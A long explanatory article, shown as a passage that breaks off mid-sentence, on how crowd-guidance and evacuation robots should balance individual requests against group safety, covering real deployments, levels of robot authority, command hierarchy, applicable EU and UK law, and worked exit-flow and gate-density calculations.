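# How crowd guidance and evacuation robots should weigh individual commands against group safety

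## What guidance robots do and when a request conflicts with the crowd's safety

Crowd guidance means steering many people through a building, station or street so that they reach their destination, or get out, without crushing one another. Stewards, police officers, signs and loudspeakers still do most of this work. For more than a decade researchers have also designed robots for it, chiefly to lead people out of burning buildings, and by the summer of 2026 Chinese cities had robots directing pedestrians and cyclists on ordinary days. Eventually someone will ask such a robot for something that works against the rest of the crowd, such as a different exit, a wait for a friend or a way past a closed gate. Few researchers have studied robots that protect a crowd by refusing a request, so anyone building one has to borrow much of the reasoning from fire safety engineering, traffic theory and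 ethics.

A *guidance robot* is a mobile machine that directs people by leading, pointing or speaking. *Guidance system* is a wider term that also covers automatically controlled signs, gates, announcements and phone apps. An *evacuee* is a person who is leaving, or should be leaving, a dangerous place. A *request* is anything a person in the crowd asks or orders the system to do, while an *instruction* comes from the people in charge. The *incident commander* is the person in charge on site during an emergency.

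### Kinds of guidance system

Wagner (2021), in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, distinguishes evacuation robots by how far they accompany the people they guide. The simplest kind drives to a fixed spot nearby, such as a corridor junction, and directs passers-by towards an exit. It may be able to broadcast messages but not answer questions. Several such robots can pass evacuees from one junction to the next, which Wagner calls a handoff. This works even if the robots are slow or cannot climb stairs, but evacuees have no help between robots. If the safe exit changes, one robot may also send people back towards the robot they just came from.

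A *shepherding* robot leads a person or group to the exit, then goes back for more people. It can slow to the pace of those behind it, change route and explain why. In Wagner's simulated emergencies, people followed an escort more readily than a robot that only pointed. But a shepherding robot is much harder to build. Wagner suggests using handoffs until most people have left, then searching for stragglers, whom the robots escort out one by one.

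A robot standing at a junction does little besides give directions, so it can often respond to one person's request without delaying everyone else. But a shepherding robot leads a group, so if it stops for one member, the whole group has to stop.

Fixed equipment does similar work. An ordinary exit sign points the same way even when there is smoke behind the door, while a changing exit sign can switch its arrow or mark a route as closed. Station gates hold people back from a full platform. Announcements reach everybody at once, so a wrong message can misdirect everyone. Wagner recounts that during the 2001 attack on the World Trade Center, evacuees were told over the public address system to return to their desks. Phone apps can offer each user a separate route. Cameras measure crowding, and people or machines use those measurements to decide whether to close a gate or redirect a queue.

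### What is in use

In 2026, large crowds are usually monitored by machines and directed by people. Seoul has published an unusually detailed plan for doing this. In October 2022 a crowd crush killed 159 people in a narrow, sloping alley in Itaewon, a nightlife district, and the city now plans Halloween around *density*, the number of people per square metre. According to Lee (2026), in *AI, drones guard nightlife districts as Seoul ramps up Halloween safety measures*, 361 AI cameras were to watch 14 districts for Halloween 2026 and automatically alert city, police and fire command centres when density reached five to six people per square metre. The plan also put 3,271 officials, police officers, firefighters and stewards on the ground and had subway trains skip the most crowded stations. 김 (2026), in *핼러윈 당일 '이태원로 전면 통제'…서울시, 인파 밀집 14곳 집중관리*, adds that the city also estimates density from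 mobile phone masts and arranged with the police and the metro operator to restrict station entrances if crowds built up. According to The Korea Times' *Police to deploy 7,800 personnel nationwide for crowd safety during Halloween* (2026), the national police planned a parallel operation with about 7,800 personnel, in which officers would direct pedestrians and restrict entry at dangerous densities.

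Saudi Arabia divides the work in much the same way at the Hajj, the annual pilgrimage to Mecca. An interior ministry official told a conference in Jeddah in November 2026 that the ministry had used smart cameras at 80 sites, with 16 AI algorithms, to analyse crowd movement and support decisions in the field, according to *مؤتمر الحج* (2026) in the Saudi daily المدينة. For the Umrah, a pilgrimage that Muslims can make at almost any time of year, the authorities also give pilgrims advice before they set out, which they can ignore. Al Amir's *Umrah pilgrims can now check live crowd levels* describes live crowd indicators for the main ritual areas in Mecca and an interactive map of the mosques in Mecca and Medina with more than 100,000 possible routes, including routes suitable for disabled visitors.

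Indian Railways relies more on space and is building holding areas for passengers at major stations (*Crowd management preparations underway at stations*, Nagaland Post, 2026). For the 2026 festival season, it also ran a control room with live camera feeds and AI-based systems covering 38 stations (Thakur, *Railways deploy AI-enabled War Room to manage festive rush at 38 stations*, 2026).

Mobile robots on public streets have mainly worked as traffic assistants. Hangzhou, in eastern China, deployed 15 on 1 May 2026 around the West Lake scenic area and the main shopping districts. People's Daily Online's *Meet China's first robot traffic police squad* (2026) describes a wheeled machine 1.88 metres tall, in police colours, that makes traffic gestures in time with the signals, reminds riders who have stopped over the line to move back, and uses a large language model to answer spoken questions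 about routes. One worked at a marathon. By late June the squad had worked 647.7 hours, issued more than 25,000 warnings and received over 2,000 public enquiries, or about three an hour. Judging by the published examples, people mostly ask the robots for directions.

The Hangzhou robots cannot stop or detain anyone. When a person ignores them, they send a record to the traffic police, and an officer decides what to do (Popa, 2026, *China's robot traffic police can do almost everything except stop you*). By August 2026, traffic robots were working in more than 20 Chinese cities, but *交警机器人在20多个城市上岗，现场看它如何指挥交通* (赵 and 何, 2026) still listed guiding crowds at large events as a future use.

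Robots that lead people out of a burning building remain research projects. In 2021 Wagner knew of autonomous shepherding robots only in simulation, although researchers had used physical robots to guide volunteers in staged emergencies. Rescue robots are further along, but they search for people rather than guide crowds. At a competition in Guangzhou in October 2026, robotic dogs located trapped people through thick smoke while their human teams directed them from a safe distance (People's Daily Online, *Robotics competition drives emergency response innovation in S China's Guangzhou*, 2026).

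Some researchers now doubt that robots should direct evacuees at all. *Beyond Collision Avoidance* (2026) reviews earlier proposals for robots as guides, moving signs and regulators of pedestrian flow. It argues instead for *passive safety*, in which the robot keeps out of the way in an emergency, citing legal liability, ethical concerns and the danger of people following a faulty machine. In *Socially-Aware Autonomous Doorway Traversal and Payload Delivery for Emergency Assistance*, Snowdy, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) describe a robot that presses door buttons ahead of evacuees, fetches equipment for rescuers and yields to people nearby. They ran 105 hardware and simulation trials to test when it should press, yield, go through a door that someone is holding or fetch the equipment first. Such a robot helps a crowd without telling it where to go, so it faces fewer of the conflicts that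 a guide does.

### How an evacuation unfolds

Fire safety engineers divide an evacuation into stages, which they worked out for buildings without robots. Some time after a fire starts, a detector or a person raises the alarm. People then delay while they finish a task, look for a colleague or wait to see what others do. After that they walk towards an exit, and if many arrive together they queue.

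People can take far longer to start leaving a building than to walk out of it. Wagner notes that many people assume an alarm is false and do nothing, and that some people were still at their desks six hours after the 1993 evacuation of the World Trade Center began. Wagner therefore thinks a robot is more likely to save time by getting people to leave than by finding them a shorter route. It could also direct them away from choke points, the narrow places where queues form.

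The stages have to fit inside the *available safe egress time*, which runs from the start of a fire until conditions on the way out become unbearable. If people need eight minutes to get out, counting the alarm, the delay, the walk and the queue, and twelve are available, they have four minutes to spare. A request that takes one of those minutes may do no harm, but in a building with no spare time the same request leaves somebody inside when the smoke descends.

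What happens at the door depends on *specific flow*, the number of people who pass per second for each metre of door or corridor width. It is density multiplied by walking speed:

specific flow = density × speed

Suppose a crowd of two people per square metre moves at 0.6 metres per second. The specific flow is 1.2 people per second per metre of width, so a door one metre wide lets 72 people out in a minute. A denser crowd can get out more slowly, because people packed together can hardly walk. At five people per square metre and 0.1 metres per second, the same door lets out only 30 people a minute. (Both speeds are illustrative.) A robot or person standing still in the doorway reduces the flow further by taking up usable width.

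A crowd can also become dangerous without a fire or an alarm, as it did in Itaewon in 2022, when people were out for the night. Such a crush has no ignition from which to measure safe egress time. The warning sign is density, which is why Seoul's cameras monitor it. A guidance system designed around the fire alarm alone would not have detected the danger that evening.

### The requests, and who pays for them

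The table lists plausible requests that a designer should at least expect. It is not based on a count from real evacuations.

| Request | Who bears the cost in an evacuation if the system grants it | Who bears it on an ordinary busy day |
|---|---|---|
| "I want another exit" | The asker, if that way is longer or smoky; people already queueing there, if others follow | Usually the asker alone; oncoming walkers, if the route runs against a one-way lane |
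| "Wait for me" | Everyone the robot is leading, and anyone stuck behind them | The group, which loses a little time |
| "Take me back for my child, my pet, my bag" | The asker; people coming the other way; evacuees still waiting for the robot; rescuers who may have to search | The asker, and people walking against them |
| "Stay with me, I cannot walk" | People the robot would otherwise have led out | Few people, if a steward can take over |
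| "Let me through, I will miss my train" | People in the space beyond the gate, if it is already full, and anyone leaving through the gate | The same people; nobody, if there is room |
| "Get out of my way" | Usually nobody; the crowd, if the robot was holding people back from a bad route or a full exit | Usually nobody |

A request endangers only the person making it if granting it doesn't take a robot away from other people, take up space the moving crowd needs, or put a rescuer in danger later. A request to walk alone to a more distant exit along an empty, smoke-free corridor nearly meets these conditions. Asking the robot to come along does not, even if the corridor is just as safe, because the robot would no longer be guiding others. The wording of a request is therefore a poor guide to its effect on others. A request for another exit may even help the crowd if the nearer exit has a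 queue and the other is empty.

Requests to go back are the clearest case of people having very different reasons but the same effect on the crowd. A parent returning for a child and a traveller returning for a suitcase take up the same width of stairs and meet the same people coming down. But the child is another person in danger who cannot speak to the robot, and a system that counts only the people in front of it will leave the child out.

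The person who cannot walk differs from most of the others in the table. If a robot refuses to open a gate, someone usually misses a train, but if it refuses to stay with a person who cannot move, that person may die. Both the person and the crowd are in danger, so it would be wrong to describe the request as an individual preference set against the group's safety.

An evacuation robot may sometimes need to refuse the request "Get out of my way," even though it seems the easiest to grant. Wagner's first principle for these robots is that they must do no harm, and blocking a passage is one of the harms named. But Wagner also cites simulation work by Jiang and colleagues in which robots near an exit improve the evacuation by acting as moving obstacles. Stepping aside for each person who complains would undo that improvement.

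A system can *refuse* a request by not doing what the person asked, *redirect* the person by offering something else, or *restrain* them by physically preventing them from doing what they want. Each is an *override* when the system acts against the person's expressed wish. A robot that declines to escort someone back upstairs is refusing, but the person can still go. A station gate that stays shut both refuses and restrains, so ordinary infrastructure can already restrain people in a way that the robots in Hangzhou cannot.

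On an ordinary day, most of these conflicts involve short delays or inconvenience, and a robot that stops to talk is doing its job. In an emergency, Wagner wants robots to give short directions, hold no question-and-answer sessions, and avoid behaviour that tempts people to stand and watch. Wagner also expects the first evacuation robots to have a daily job, such as cleaning hallway floors, and to switch to evacuation when an alarm sounds. Such a robot would need a second trigger for when a crowd grows too dense but no alarm has sounded. It would also have to change how it treats people who could stop it to ask the way a minute earlier.

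## Deciding how much authority the robot has

How a robot should treat someone who wants to stop and ask it a question depends on what its designers have allowed it to do. For example, it can refuse to open a gate only if it controls the gate. A robot's authority can range from only getting out of the way to physically stopping people. The more authority it has, the more requests it will have to refuse and the more harm it will do when it is wrong.

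### Five levels of authority

| Level | What the crowd could gain | What could go wrong | Whom the robot answers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep out of the way | A clear corridor | The robot withholds help, or parks in a bad place | The building operator, who chooses the parking places |
| Inform | Current news about blocked or crowded exits | One wrong message misdirects many people | The person who approved the messages, then whoever runs the emergency |
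| Lead | An escort for people who are lost or reluctant to leave | People follow a robot that is lost; a group waits when its leader stops | A named member of staff who can watch the robot and recall it |
| Control gates | Fewer people entering a space that is already full | A closed gate traps people or builds a crush behind it | The control room, which the incident commander can overrule |
| Physically block | Somebody walking towards a fire stops | Falls, people crushed against the machine, unlawful detention | The incident commander, if a site permits this at all |

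Designers have to consider how much authority people will think a robot has, as well as how much it really has. Wagner wants evacuation robots to behave like authority figures, with police-style beacons, forceful gestures and firm commands, because people may not comply otherwise. Wagner accepts a robot demanding that people leave, but thinks it is probably unethical for the robot to threaten them. A commanding robot may have no power over anyone who walks past it, but a frightened visitor cannot know that and may obey it as if it were a police officer.

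The lower levels of authority are also closer to working. Wagner rated each approach on the technology readiness scale, which runs from 1 for a basic principle to 9 for a system proven in use. Robots that drive to a fixed spot and point scored 5 to 6, chains of such robots 4 to 5, and robots that escort people about 3. These ratings are from 2021 and may understate what current robots can do. Wagner's review includes no trial in which a robot closed a gate on someone or held a person back.

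### The case for keeping out of the way

Zhou, Hunt and Bode argue for passive safety in *Beyond Collision Avoidance* and think that liability and trust problems largely rule out a guiding role. They warn that people may follow a faulty robot, and that lost trust takes time to recover even if the robot explains itself. They base both points on earlier experiments. Their liability argument is less developed, because they cite no statute or court case.

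A robot that is supposed to keep out of the way still has to do something when people come running towards it. The usual fallback is to freeze, but several frozen robots in a narrow corridor are several obstacles. Zhou and colleagues compared freezing with three alternatives in a video game. Each of their 56 participants started in a virtual hotel room, heard a fire alarm, and had to get down a corridor 30 metres long and 2.2 metres wide with four robots in it. Half of them had a plain corridor and half had one with niches just large enough for a robot. Everyone played four rounds, one for each behaviour:

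- *Hide*: the robots pulled into the niches, or over to the walls if there were none.
- *LineEscape*: the robots travelled along the walls in the direction of escape.
- *Freeze*: the robots stopped where they were.
- *ShortestPath*: the robots drove to the exit down the middle of the corridor.

Participants then ranked the behaviours from 1 (best) to 4 (worst), and Hide was the clear favourite in both corridors. The mean ranks were 1.29 for Hide, 2.25 for LineEscape, 2.91 for Freeze and 3.55 for ShortestPath. With niches, Hide also increased the closest distance between participant and robot from 0.81 to 1.66 metres.

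In the LineEscape study, people in the corridor with niches felt more delayed than people in the plain corridor, although their recorded movements showed no significant difference. Zhou and colleagues suggest that participants expected the robots to use the niches and minded when they didn't. That is plausible, but the effect was small and nobody asked participants what they had expected.

Each participant met the robots alone, although the system is meant for crowds. LineEscape and ShortestPath draw on research showing that obstacles moving with a crowd, or a divider down the middle, can help people get through, so the ranking might change in a packed corridor. The participants were also all aged 18 to 34 and saw the robots only on a screen. A safety rule in the game stopped any robot within 1.5 metres of the participant, so a ShortestPath robot could stop in the middle of the corridor,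 which may explain part of its bad score.

The experiment helps a designer choose how a robot should give way, and it is a good reason not to rely on freezing. But none of the four behaviours involved guiding anyone, so it cannot show whether people would have done better or worse with a guide.

### The case for guiding people

Visitors often don't know where the nearest exit is, and many head back to the door they came in by. Smoke can hide the signs. Wagner says people are often confused at the start of an emergency, when information and leadership could get them moving. Firefighters arrive later and take risks to reach them. At night, a hotel may have few staff to knock on doors. A robot already in the building could start helping at once, but it would lose that advantage if it only kept out of the way.

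Guidance only helps if people follow it. In a virtual experiment that Wagner ran with Nayyar, a robot offered to guide participants to an exit on the right. When it escorted them, 75 per cent followed. When robots only pointed the way from one junction to the next, 27 per cent did. If participants also saw a crowd running to the left, those figures fell to 45 and 2 per cent. If the robot had made a mistake earlier as well, fewer than 12 per cent followed it even when it escorted them. Wagner also describes a test by Boukas and colleagues in which about 12 per cent of evacuees followed a physical robot.

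Guidance can still help when the figures are low. Wagner cites earlier work in which survival improved greatly when only a small share of evacuees received directions, presumably because others copied them or heard from them. But a robot that only points may have almost no effect when the crowd is already going the wrong way, which is when people need it most. Leading people gives the robot more influence, which also makes a fault more dangerous.

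A cautious operator would therefore start with robots that stay out of people's way and give information, and let them lead only in buildings where trials show that they work better than signs and staff. Wagner's principles support this approach, since the first is to do no harm and the roadmap begins with robots that point. Both sides would keep an untested robot out of the way, but they disagree about whether testing could ever justify giving it more authority.

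Gates need a different test because staff at stations and stadiums already close them. The issue is whether software should close a gate without a person's agreement. Until someone has tested automatic closing, software can open gates on its own, but a person should decide when to close them. It is hard to justify letting robots physically block people in a first system, because a robot heavy enough to stop an adult can also knock over a child, and if someone gets past it, the robot still obstructs everyone behind them.

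### Who may give the robot orders

Wagner expects firefighters and other responders to take control of robots eventually, but does not rank them against others who might give orders. A sensible ranking can draw on how people already run emergencies.

The incident commander should come first, because that person has the widest view of the incident and the emergency services have legal powers that a robot's owner lacks. In England, for example, the Fire and Rescue Services Act 2004 lets authorised firefighters close a road or keep people out of a place. Venue staff come next. They know the building and are usually there first, so the senior person on duty is in charge until a commander takes over.

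The owner should exercise most of its authority before an emergency, by choosing what the robot may do, where it parks and which messages it carries. Once people are in danger, a manager at a distant head office should not be able to send the robot to protect stock or withdraw it to prevent damage to it. If the owner also runs the venue, the duty manager on site acts for it as both owner and operator.

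People in the crowd rank last in authority to direct others, but they keep control of their own movements and can walk away from a robot that only informs or leads. They may also know something nobody else does. If a woman coming up the stairs shouts that there is smoke below, the robot should treat that as evidence, check it against its own sensors and pass the report on. Anyone should also be able to stop the robot from running into them.

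Rank determines who directs the robot, but a senior person can be wrong. In the World Trade Center, for example, a mistaken announcement sent people back to their desks. If the commander orders a route where the robot's sensors detect fire, the robot should warn the commander about the fire and stop sending people that way until the commander has seen the warning and confirmed or changed the order.

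Large sites complicate this because a shopping centre may sit on top of a station that another company runs. The Home Office's *Terrorism (Protection of Premises) Act 2025* (2026), guidance on a British law about preparing venues for attacks, describes a duty for overlapping operators to co-ordinate as far as is reasonably practicable. For robots, that means the operators need to agree beforehand who commands them at the boundary.

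The robot also has to identify who is speaking. A uniform is weak evidence, since anyone can buy a high-visibility jacket, and a breathing mask muffles the voice and hides the face. Staff can carry a coded card or handset. Fire crews may come from any of several stations, so it makes more sense to give them a key switch or control panel at the entrance they use. Lifts designed for firefighters already have a switch that gives the crew control and makes the lift ignore ordinary calls.

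The robot should require more proof for orders that could do more harm if they were false. Passing on an unverified report of an injured person does little harm. Reversing an escape route on a stranger's order could kill people, so that order needs a verified source. Refusing a genuine commander is also dangerous, so a firefighter must be able to switch the robot off by hand and push it aside.

Taking over a robot can draw it away from people who need it. Wagner imagines an emergency call operator steering one through a building to see what is happening. That robot would leave its junction, so the operator's screen should show whether anyone is still relying on it for directions.

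Radio links often fail behind thick concrete, and the building's Wi-Fi, which Wagner counts on to make the robots' task easier, may go down with the power. A robot that has lost contact cannot receive changes to the plan, so it should do less. It can keep pointing along the default route in the building's evacuation plan as long as its sensors show that the route is clear. If it is already leading a group, it should finish the journey and then park away from the exit. It should not start holding anyone back. All the robots in a chain need the same default, or one may send people down a corridor and the next send them back.

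Choosing a safe default is harder for gates, because the safe position depends on the emergency. An open gate lets people escape a fire but may let an attacker in. For most venues, it is better for a gate to open when it loses contact, since people behind a locked gate cannot save themselves. The site has to make that choice in advance, because a disconnected gate cannot receive instructions.

### Switching from everyday to emergency mode

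A robot with an everyday job needs a clear signal that the job has changed. The building's alarm works well for the two lowest levels of authority, because a false alarm would only make the robot move aside or tell people about an exit. Any visitor could then trigger the change by breaking the glass on an alarm point, which is reasonable when people could die because of a delay.

An alarm may not identify the emergency. During the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, gunfire set off the fire alarm and some students came out into the corridors. Wagner notes that people may need to shelter indoors during a shooting or a tornado, when a robot could patrol the corridors and broadcast warnings. A robot with only an evacuation mode would lead them outdoors. The Home Office guidance distinguishes four procedures: *evacuation* moves people out, *invacuation* moves them to a safer place inside,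 *lockdown* secures a site so that nobody enters or leaves, and *communication* warns people and gives them instructions.

Who or what can trigger a mode should depend on how much authority that mode gives the robot. An alarm or a density sensor can trigger a mode in which the robot informs people. A trained member of staff should confirm the type of emergency before the robot leads anyone, unless the site has tested letting it lead people automatically in fires. Only the control room or the incident commander should start a mode that closes gates. Seoul also leaves such restrictions to officials.

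The person in charge should also end the emergency, by explicitly releasing the robots. Staff may silence an alarm while they investigate, so a silent alarm doesn't prove that it is safe, and a timer is even less reliable. The robot should make any change of mode obvious with different lights and one short sentence, because someone may be asking it for directions to the toilets when the alarm sounds. It should also record who made each change and when, for investigators.

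### The law and standards in December 2026

Much of the law written with these systems in mind has passed but does not yet apply.

| Rule | Position in early December 2026 | Next date |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: systems that are high-risk because of their use | High-risk duties do not yet apply | 2 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act: systems that are high-risk because of product safety law | High-risk duties do not yet apply | 2 August 2028 |
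| EU Machinery Regulation | The older Machinery Directive still applies | 20 January 2027; new AI requirements by 2 August 2028 |
| ISO 13482 | Voluntary standard | None fixed by law |
| UK Terrorism (Protection of Premises) Act 2025 | Passed, but venues' duties are not in force | Expected in spring 2027 |
| UK Equality Act 2010 | In force | None |

The two AI Act dates reflect a postponement that the EU adopted in the summer of 2026, which the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte explains in *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026). It is harder to tell whether a guidance robot counts as high-risk. The listed uses include dispatching emergency services and, according to the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, safety components in running road traffic and utilities. None of the Commission's draft examples for emergency services involves guiding a crowd. The nearest is a tool that gives an on-site commander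 data from rescue robots, which the Commission exempts from the high-risk rules because the tool only organises facts. A robot directing street traffic, as in Hangzhou, would fit the list better than one leading people out of a hotel.

A robot's legal class can also depend on product safety law. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), software is a safety component if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety, or if its failure would endanger them. Software that only provides convenience or everyday assistance does not qualify. Software that directs people out of a fire would therefore almost certainly qualify, even if software on the same robot that directs them to a shop would not. A manufacturer that adds an emergency mode to a cleaning robot may change the robot's legal class on this basis, but only if the robot also requires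 an independent safety assessment.

The EU is moving the AI requirements for machines into machinery law. According to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, the Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. The regulation replaces the old directive on 20 January 2027, a date IBF Solutions lists among corrections to the original text.

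Those requirements include human oversight. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the people assigned to oversee a high-risk system be able to override it and halt it "in a safe state". A guidance robot that halts in a narrow corridor may not be in a safe state, so its stop button should send it to a niche or a wall if it can still move. The article gives the power of override to the overseers, not to an evacuee who disagrees with the robot.

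Manufacturers can use the international standard ISO 13482 to show that a robot is safe around people. Its 2014 edition covers personal care robots and deals with hazards such as collisions, instability and wrong autonomous decisions. It excludes robots for military or "public force" use, so it probably doesn't cover a police robot for crowd control. ISO has worked on a second edition for service robots more generally, so a builder should check which edition is current.

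In Britain, the 2025 Act will apply to many premises that expect at least 200 people at a time, with further duties for those that expect at least 800. The UK Parliament's *Publication of statutory guidance for the Terrorism (Protection of Premises) Act 2025* (2026), a ministerial statement from April, confirmed that the requirements were not yet enforceable. In *SIA launches consultation on section 12 guidance for Martyn's Law* (2026), the regulator, the Security Industry Authority, said it expected them to begin in spring 2027. The Home Office defines the four procedures as actions that staff can take. A robot could help with them, but the person or organisation in control of the premises remains responsible.

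The Home Office also reminds venues that fire safety law and the Equality Act still apply. The Act requires service providers to make reasonable adjustments for disabled people, so an evacuation plan that works only for people who can use stairs is hard to defend. In England, separate regulations that took effect in April 2026 require those responsible for taller blocks of flats to offer an individual assessment to residents who could not get out without help. These duties limit what a designer can settle with a general rule. If a robot will never stay with one person, the plan has to name someone who will and the equipment they will use.

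None of these rules sets out when a robot may refuse, redirect or restrain an evacuee. An operator has to decide that in its own emergency plan, and if someone is hurt, a court will probably judge the decision under the ordinary law of negligence. Restraint could also lead to a claim of false imprisonment. In *Bird v Jones*, an English case of 1845, police stopped a man from walking through a part of Hammersmith Bridge closed off for spectators at a regatta. The court held that they had not imprisoned him, because he was free to go back the way he came. The same reasoning might protect an operator whose robot blocks one corridor and leaves another open, but it would not apply if a gate closed the only way out.

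## Working out what one person's request costs the others

None of these laws specifies how much one person's request may delay or endanger everyone else, so the operator has to estimate the effect before deciding what to refuse. On an ordinary day, the operator can add up the time that everyone loses. In a fire, it should count the people still inside when the available safe egress time runs out. This is a better measure than average delay, because a plan with a low average can still leave people behind. CFPA-E (2023), the European confederation of fire protection associations, describes how to plan evacuations around such a time limit.

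### How fast people get through a door

The handbook of the Society of Fire Protection Engineers (SFPE), which fire engineers often use, gives a maximum flow through a doorway of about 1.3 people per second per metre of usable width. The usable width excludes roughly 15 centimetres on each side, because people keep clear of the frame. At that rate, a door with one metre of usable width lets one person through about every 0.77 seconds.

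If a robot lets one person in at the front of a queue of 100, each of the 100 waits another 0.77 seconds, a combined delay of 77 seconds. Someone who joins at the back delays nobody already in the queue.

In the handbook's formula for level ground, speed falls in a straight line as density rises, which gives

specific flow = 1.4 × density × (1 − 0.266 × density)

Flow peaks at about 1.3 people per second per metre of width, when there are 1.9 people per square metre. At three people per square metre it falls to 0.85, because people have to wait for the person in front to move before they can take a full step. The formula predicts no movement at 3.8 people per square metre, but real crowds keep shuffling forward at much higher densities, so the formula can't be used to predict a severe crush.

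At around five or six people per square metre, the level at which Seoul's cameras raise an alert, bodies press against each other and a push can travel through the crowd. People can no longer choose to stop or turn round. Those who die in a crush usually suffocate because the pressure keeps their chests from expanding. An extra person therefore endangers the others when the crowd is dense, whereas in a thin crowd the effect is to delay them.

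The flow of people through real doors varies a lot. Gwynne, Kratchman and Kuligowski argue that an engineer who looks only at width can overestimate the flow, because it also depends on how the door opens and how people behave at it. Dutch building rules have allowed for 2.25 people per second per metre of width, while fire brigades there were used to allowing at most 1.5.

### Whether rushing slows a crowd down

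In 2000 Helbing, Farkas and Vicsek published a simulation in which people who tried harder to get through a narrow exit took longer to do it. This became known as the *faster is slower* effect. Helbing's later review, *Traffic and Related Self-Driven Many-Particle Systems*, attributes it to a bottleneck combined with strong friction between bodies. People wedge themselves into an arch across the doorway, and nobody gets out until the arch breaks.

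Garcimartín, Zuriguel and colleagues (2014), in *Experimental evidence of the “Faster Is Slower” effect*, tested this with 85 architecture students and a door 75 centimetres wide. In five runs the students left as fast as they could without pushing, and in seven they could push and jostle but not shove violently. They took 0.32 seconds per person without pushing and 0.38 seconds with it. Pushing got the first ten or so out faster, but after that the door clogged more often and for longer. *Two dimensional outflows for cellular automata with shuffle updates* (2015) gives the usual increase in time as 15 to 20 per cent, and adds that nobody had shown the effect in ordinary conditions, when people hardly touch.

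A larger experiment in Melbourne found the opposite. *When ‘push’ does not come to ‘shove’* (2019) reports on 114 people who left through doors 60 to 120 centimetres wide at three levels of urgency. Rushing got them out sooner at every width, even when density behind the door reached nine people per square metre. The paper suggests that rushing slows people down only when they shove aggressively. That may be right, but the students in the earlier experiment also had instructions not to shove violently, so the line between rushing and aggressive shoving is unclear. Door width may also matter. *When slower is faster* (2015) describes an aircraft evacuation study in which competing for the exit slowed people down at narrow doors and sped them up at wide ones.

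A guidance robot therefore can't assume that one person's hurry slows everyone else. A better reason to discourage pushing is that nine people per square metre is dangerous, however quickly they are getting out.

### A fire with two exits

Suppose 300 people are in a hall when a fire starts, and all of them set off at once at 1.2 metres per second. Exit A is 20 metres away and one metre wide. Exit B is 80 metres away and two metres wide. (Both are usable widths.) For each exit, the time until the last person is out is roughly

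time = distance ÷ 1.2 + people ÷ (1.3 × width)

| What people do | Using A | Using B | Last person out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone takes the nearer exit | 300 | 0 | 247 s |
| Everyone takes the wider exit | 0 | 300 | 182 s |
| Best split | 143 | 157 | 127 s |
| Robot leaves; 40 people switch from B to A | 183 | 117 | 158 s |

In the best split, the queues at both exits clear at the same moment. If one exit cleared earlier, it would stand empty while people still queued at the other.

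Suppose a robot stands at the junction where people choose an exit and sends some of them to B. A visitor asks it for an escort, and it leaves the junction. As a result, 40 people who would have walked to B take the nearer exit, A. At 1.3 people per second, they add about 31 seconds to the queue there. If the hall stays safe for 150 seconds, about ten people are still inside when that time is up, even though exit B has been empty since about 112 seconds.

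The visitor has hardly added to the queue. The harm comes from leaving the junction unattended, so a steward or a changing exit sign that took over there could prevent nearly all of it. The length of the escort alone therefore does not measure the harm to others.

The best plan finishes 23 seconds early, which is enough time for another 30 people to get through exit A. Up to 30 people can therefore switch to that exit without leaving anybody inside, but each additional person who switches leaves one more behind.

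### One exemption and a policy of exemptions

A station gate admits four people a second to a platform of 200 square metres, and people leave the platform at the same rate. There are 600 people on the platform, or three per square metre. Exceptions for people who say they will miss their train then let in one more person a second. After 400 seconds there are 1,000 people on the platform, or five per square metre.

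A single exemption adds 0.005 people per square metre, which nobody could notice. If the software assesses each request separately, it will grant them all, because each one is harmless by itself. But the same software handles every request, so if it grants one person an exemption, it will grant one to everyone who gives the same reason, and passengers would soon learn which reason works.

The operator therefore has to work out how the rule would affect crowding. This platform can take 400 extra people before it reaches five per square metre. Over a two-hour peak, that allows one exemption every 18 seconds. To stay below four per square metre, the gate could allow one every 36 seconds. Gates serving the same platform would have to share that allowance, because the platform could overfill even if each gate kept to its own limit.

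This estimate is optimistic because people leave a platform more slowly when it is crowded. If the outflow drops from 4 to 3.5 people a second once density reaches four, density will reach five after 333 seconds instead of 400. People also bunch around stairs and train doors, so density there will be well above the average.

The gate can grant exemptions without adding to the crowd if it holds back one person from the ordinary queue for each person it lets through early. The density then stays at three, and everyone the exempted person overtakes waits another quarter of a second. The exemption becomes a question of fairness between passengers, which is a much easier problem than a crush.

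### When everyone picks the quickest route

The people in the hall did badly when they all chose the nearest exit, but the cause was poor information rather than selfishness. The last of them left through A after 247 seconds, and a selfish person who knew that walking to the empty exit B would take only 67 seconds would have gone there.

When everyone is well informed and selfish, the result is what traffic theory calls a *user equilibrium*. Nobody could get there sooner by changing route, so all the routes in use take equally long. In a *system optimum*, the average travel time is as low as possible. *Pedestrian Route Choice by Iterated Equilibrium Search* (2014) applies both ideas to people on foot. In the hall, if people choose one after another and can see both queues, they arrive at the best split by themselves, so the robot helps just by telling people what they can't see.

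When people arrive gradually, letting each person choose the quickest exit can slow the group as a whole. Suppose the same 300 people come down a staircase into the hall at 2.6 a second. Everyone uses A at first because it has no queue, and B stays empty for 50 seconds, until the wait at A also reaches 50 seconds. The last person gets out 182 seconds after the first one entered the hall, and the average trip takes 56 seconds. A robot could do better by sending every second person to B for the first 90 seconds and everyone to A after that. The last person would then get out at 157 seconds, and the average trip would take 39 seconds. But about 118 people would have walked for 67 seconds to reach B, while those beside them got out through A in 17.

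If one of those 118 asks to use the nearer exit, the request is reasonable, but granting it leaves the others somewhat worse off. In *User Equilibrium Route Assignment for Microscopic Pedestrian Simulation*, Kretz, Lehmann and Hofsäß (2014) ask whether a planner may send a few people on worse routes to benefit many, and leave the question open. They recommend planning for the user equilibrium, partly because they suspect it is usually close to the optimum in real buildings.

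Roughgarden and Tardos (2001), in *How Bad is Selfish Routing?*, proved that if the delay on every link rises in a straight line with traffic, selfish routing, where each driver takes the fastest route available, results in at most 4/3 of the lowest possible total travel time. Christodoulou, Mehlhorn and Pyrga (2012), in *Improving the Price of Anarchy for Selfish Routing via Coordination Mechanisms*, point out that two roads are enough to reach that limit. One road always takes an hour. The other takes an hour if everybody uses it, half an hour if half of them do, and so on. Selfish drivers all take the second road, since it is never slower, and everyone spends an hour. If half of them took the first road, the average would be 45 minutes.

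The same theory separates what a traveller suffers from what that traveller costs everyone else. If x people use a link and the delay is ℓ(x), one more person adds

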